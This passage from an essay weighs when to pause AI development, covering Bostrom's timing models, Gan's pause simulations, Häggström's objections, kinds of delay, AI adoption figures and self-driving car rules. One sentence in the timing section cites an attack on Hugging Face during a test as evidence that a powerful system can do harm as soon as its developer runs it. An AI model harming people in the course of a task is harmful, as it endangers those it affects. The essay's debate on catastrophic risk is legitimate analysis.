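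A short pause at the start of the second phase would therefore achieve more than the same pause earlier. In many of his scenarios the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years, and in some it is worth speeding up the first phase to reach the second sooner. He summarises the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, developers should let the results determine the launch date, launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting longer if it keeps failing.

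Gan (2026), who also modelled the three racing laboratories, examines the same question of timing in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The paper again starts from the scenario with a 75% risk of catastrophe in 18 months. Pausing for 12 months at the very beginning and using the freed computing power for safety research cuts the risk to 15%. A later pause does no better, because knowledge gained early protects every later model.

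Gan finds that waiting to pause lowers risk noticeably only if stronger models make safety research more productive and much of what researchers learn from early models also becomes useless. If productivity triples over the 18 months and half the early knowledge is lost, the best time to pause is just after month nine. Even then, the risk is only slightly lower, at 27% compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

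Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so the percentages are only illustrative. But Gan's assumptions, and Joshua Gans's about learning through use, cast doubt on a pause as late as the one Bostrom recommends. In Gan's model, a powerful system is dangerous as soon as its developer runs it, so a pause that begins after the system is built has its own risks. In Bostrom's main models, the AI danger comes only at launch. The attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test, fits Gan's assumption better. If Gans is right, some harms appear only in wide use, and studying a system before deployment will not reveal them.

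### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom warns that a badly made pause could do more harm than good. Among the dangers he lists are these:

- A pause comes too early and seems pointless, so people refuse to pause later when it would help.
- Development moves to secret programmes, the military or less cooperative countries.
- Chips and algorithms go on improving, so that AI advances in a sudden and more dangerous leap once the pause ends.
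- Governments build a powerful apparatus of control to enforce the pause, and keep it.
- A temporary pause becomes permanent because nobody is ever ready to end it.

He does not estimate how likely any of these is. Reducing some of them can also make others more likely, since stricter enforcement discourages secret development but risks giving the state too much control.

Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead to pause and take precautions. This needs no new authority, and the pause ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he acknowledges that close competition leaves little room for such a pause, and that current leads last only a few months. His advice therefore depends on restraint at the point where the race models predict developers will be least careful. If all the leading companies hurry to develop advanced AI, several may succeed at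 about the same time, and none can then slow its deployment without letting another go first. Somebody would have to arrange the pause beforehand, which is roughly what the employees' letter of July 2026 requested.

### Whose interests count

The mathematician Olle Häggström found Bostrom's paper reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it leaves out much of what living people want, since many care what happens to humanity after their own deaths. Bostrom considers people's concern for others, but only for those now alive, and he concludes that people's love for their grandchildren and for their grandparents roughly cancels out.

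Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like these risks. He thinks most would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of a thousand years. He cites no survey, so this is a guess, but Bostrom offers no evidence that people would agree to the trade either.

Häggström's strongest point is that nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone, whereas a patient can refuse surgery. He thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. A long pause also binds people who did not choose it, including dying patients who would gladly take the risk. But the two impositions are not equal, because extinction, unlike a pause, cannot be reversed.

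Finally, Häggström accuses Bostrom of having set up the paper so that he can answer any objection to its conclusion by saying he only worked out where one ethical view leads. Bostrom does say in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the analysis supports no particular policy by itself. In the online discussion of the paper, he added that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct overall, but thought it might be one part of a better view. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but it means that nobody can cite the 97% as his considered estimate of an acceptable risk.

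Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can stand for the share of humanity expected to die. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. The average would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, more than the 40 years expected without a launch, so the launch is worthwhile under the simple model. Most people would call this mass murder. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone, because the survivors could have children.

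The objection also applies to the models that allow waiting. With safety progress of 10% a year, launching at a 19% risk would be equivalent to killing about 1.5 billion people for the benefit of the rest. Bostrom replied that the simple comparison shows only the conditions under which life expectancy rises, and that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance. The second reply is somewhat persuasive, since an equal risk for everyone is fairer than a massacre, but it implies that life expectancy alone cannot settle the question.

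### If future people count

Bostrom himself had argued for safety over speed two decades earlier. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimated that every second of delay in settling nearby galaxies loses the chance of more than ten trillion human lives. He still put safety first, because extinction would lose all future lives, while a delay loses only a small fraction of them. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is ten million, so he concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

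The two papers are consistent. Bostrom had already written in 2003 that someone with a person-affecting view should put more weight on speed, because people now alive must survive long enough to benefit. The 2026 paper develops that exception in detail.

The 2026 case for speed weakens quickly if future people count for something, even far less than they do in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). In the earlier example with 50% risk and 10% progress, the best delay was 9.4 years and the risk at launch was 19%. If we add humanity's survival to Bostrom's formula, and value it as much as giving 1,400 years of life to everyone now alive, the best delay rises to about 17 years and the risk falls to 8%. If survival matters ten times as much, the delay is about 39 years and the risk is under 1%.

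### Three kinds of delay

Bostrom's calculation concerns the arrival of superintelligence, but people often use the same argument against any rule on AI. A rule can delay the development of a new capability, the release of a finished model, or the adoption of a model already on sale.

| What comes late | Example | What people can still use |
|---|---|---|
| **New capability** | Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks before pretraining | Every model already on sale |
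| **Release** | Anthropic's restriction of Mythos in early 2026 | Older models, and the new one for selected users |
| **Adoption** | A temporary ban on AI in a sector where it could do great damage | The same model in other sectors |

The AI Futures Project's simulation suggests that a six-week delay by Anthropic postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. At 170,000 deaths a day, that would mean 340,000 to 510,000 more deaths, even if superintelligence ended all deaths on the day it arrived. Counting all six weeks would give about 7 million deaths, which confuses Anthropic's delay with the delay in dangerous capabilities. The smaller toll is still enormous, but lowering the risk of extinction by less than one hundredth of a percentage point would, in expectation, save as many people now alive.

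Gan estimates what customers lose when capability comes late. Under one strict policy, a laboratory spends a year only on safety research, then follows its normal development schedule a year late, with all spare computing power going to safety. Customers get nothing for 30 months but lose only 13% of the service's value over five years, because most of that value comes from the far better models and larger data centres of the later years. Under a milder version, they lose about 4%. These averages understate the loss to someone who needs the service within the first two years.

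A developer can delay a system's public release while giving some users early access. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models when to publish a system's weights, and includes a period in which selected defenders can use the system before the public. Its calculation includes both the yearly loss from waiting and the harm that occurs during the wait. Early access could give hospitals and banks time to repair their software before attackers get the same system, though businesses that weren't selected would still have to wait.

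### How much could existing models do?

If companies have barely begun to use the models they can already buy, delaying better ones may do less harm than it seems. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cites US Census figures showing that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, reaching half of all firms would take more than four and a half years, though adoption may well speed up.

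Large companies are further ahead. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Evidently, companies can buy AI much faster than they can reorganise work to profit from it.

So existing models can probably still provide a great deal of benefit in routine work such as translation, customer service, programming and medical note-taking. The adoption figures do not prove this, however, because some firms may have stayed away over the mistakes current models make and would adopt better ones. An adoption rate also does not distinguish a firm where one employee uses AI from a hospital that has rebuilt its procedures around it.

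*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) argues that finishing a model late does little harm if the amount of AI that customers can be served grows over time at the same rate regardless of when the model is finished. A hospital that will not have suitable records until 2029 loses little if a model arrives in 2028 instead of 2027. But if the hospital starts preparing only when the model arrives, it loses the full year.

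Medical research is the most important benefit that may need newer models. Existing systems can help scientists search the literature, analyse data and design molecules, but a cure for Alzheimer's disease or a treatment for ageing may require abilities that no current model has. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments must pass through long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. But a delay in discovery would still harm patients. If a drug needs eight years of testing, finding it a year later means that patients get it a year later, just as a pause in 1974 could have held back insulin by some months.

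Medical progress with narrower tools would also change Bostrom's calculation. If medicine doubled the average remaining life to 80 years without superintelligence, the best delay in the case with 50% risk and 10% progress would rise from 9.4 years to about 15. Funding the use of existing AI in medical research could therefore save lives now and reduce the harm of waiting for safer superintelligence.

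### Rules on uses delay benefits too

Self-driving cars are the clearest case in which a rule on one use could lead to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) of the research organisation RAND compared several policies. One allowed the cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver. The others kept them off the road until they were 75% or 90% safer. In some scenarios, waiting led to more than half a million additional American deaths over several decades, and it did not save lives in the long run in any scenario they examined.

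Most of the loss comes from the later years. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If self-driving cars did a tenth of the driving and were 10% safer, they would save roughly 400 lives a year. At 85% safer they would save 3,400, and more as they spread. Kalra and Groves assumed that the cars improve partly through experience on the road, so a ban delays both their use and their improvement. This is the learning by doing that Gans describes. The estimate would shrink if developers could learn as much from simulations and test tracks.

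Kusano and colleagues (2025), researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles of travel by its driverless cars in four American cities with human driving on similar roads. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Waymo was evaluating its own product, and the study covered too few miles to show much about deaths, since Americans have only a little more than one road death per 100 million miles. If injuries are a fair guide, Waymo's cars would have met RAND's 75% standard but not its 90% one.

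Regulators had options between a ban and unlimited release. California let companies test self-driving cars with a safety driver, then without one, and then carry paying passengers, under separate permits. In October 2023 the state suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a rival of Waymo, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had struck. The public lost Cruise's driverless service, but Waymo kept carrying passengers and collecting evidence about safety.
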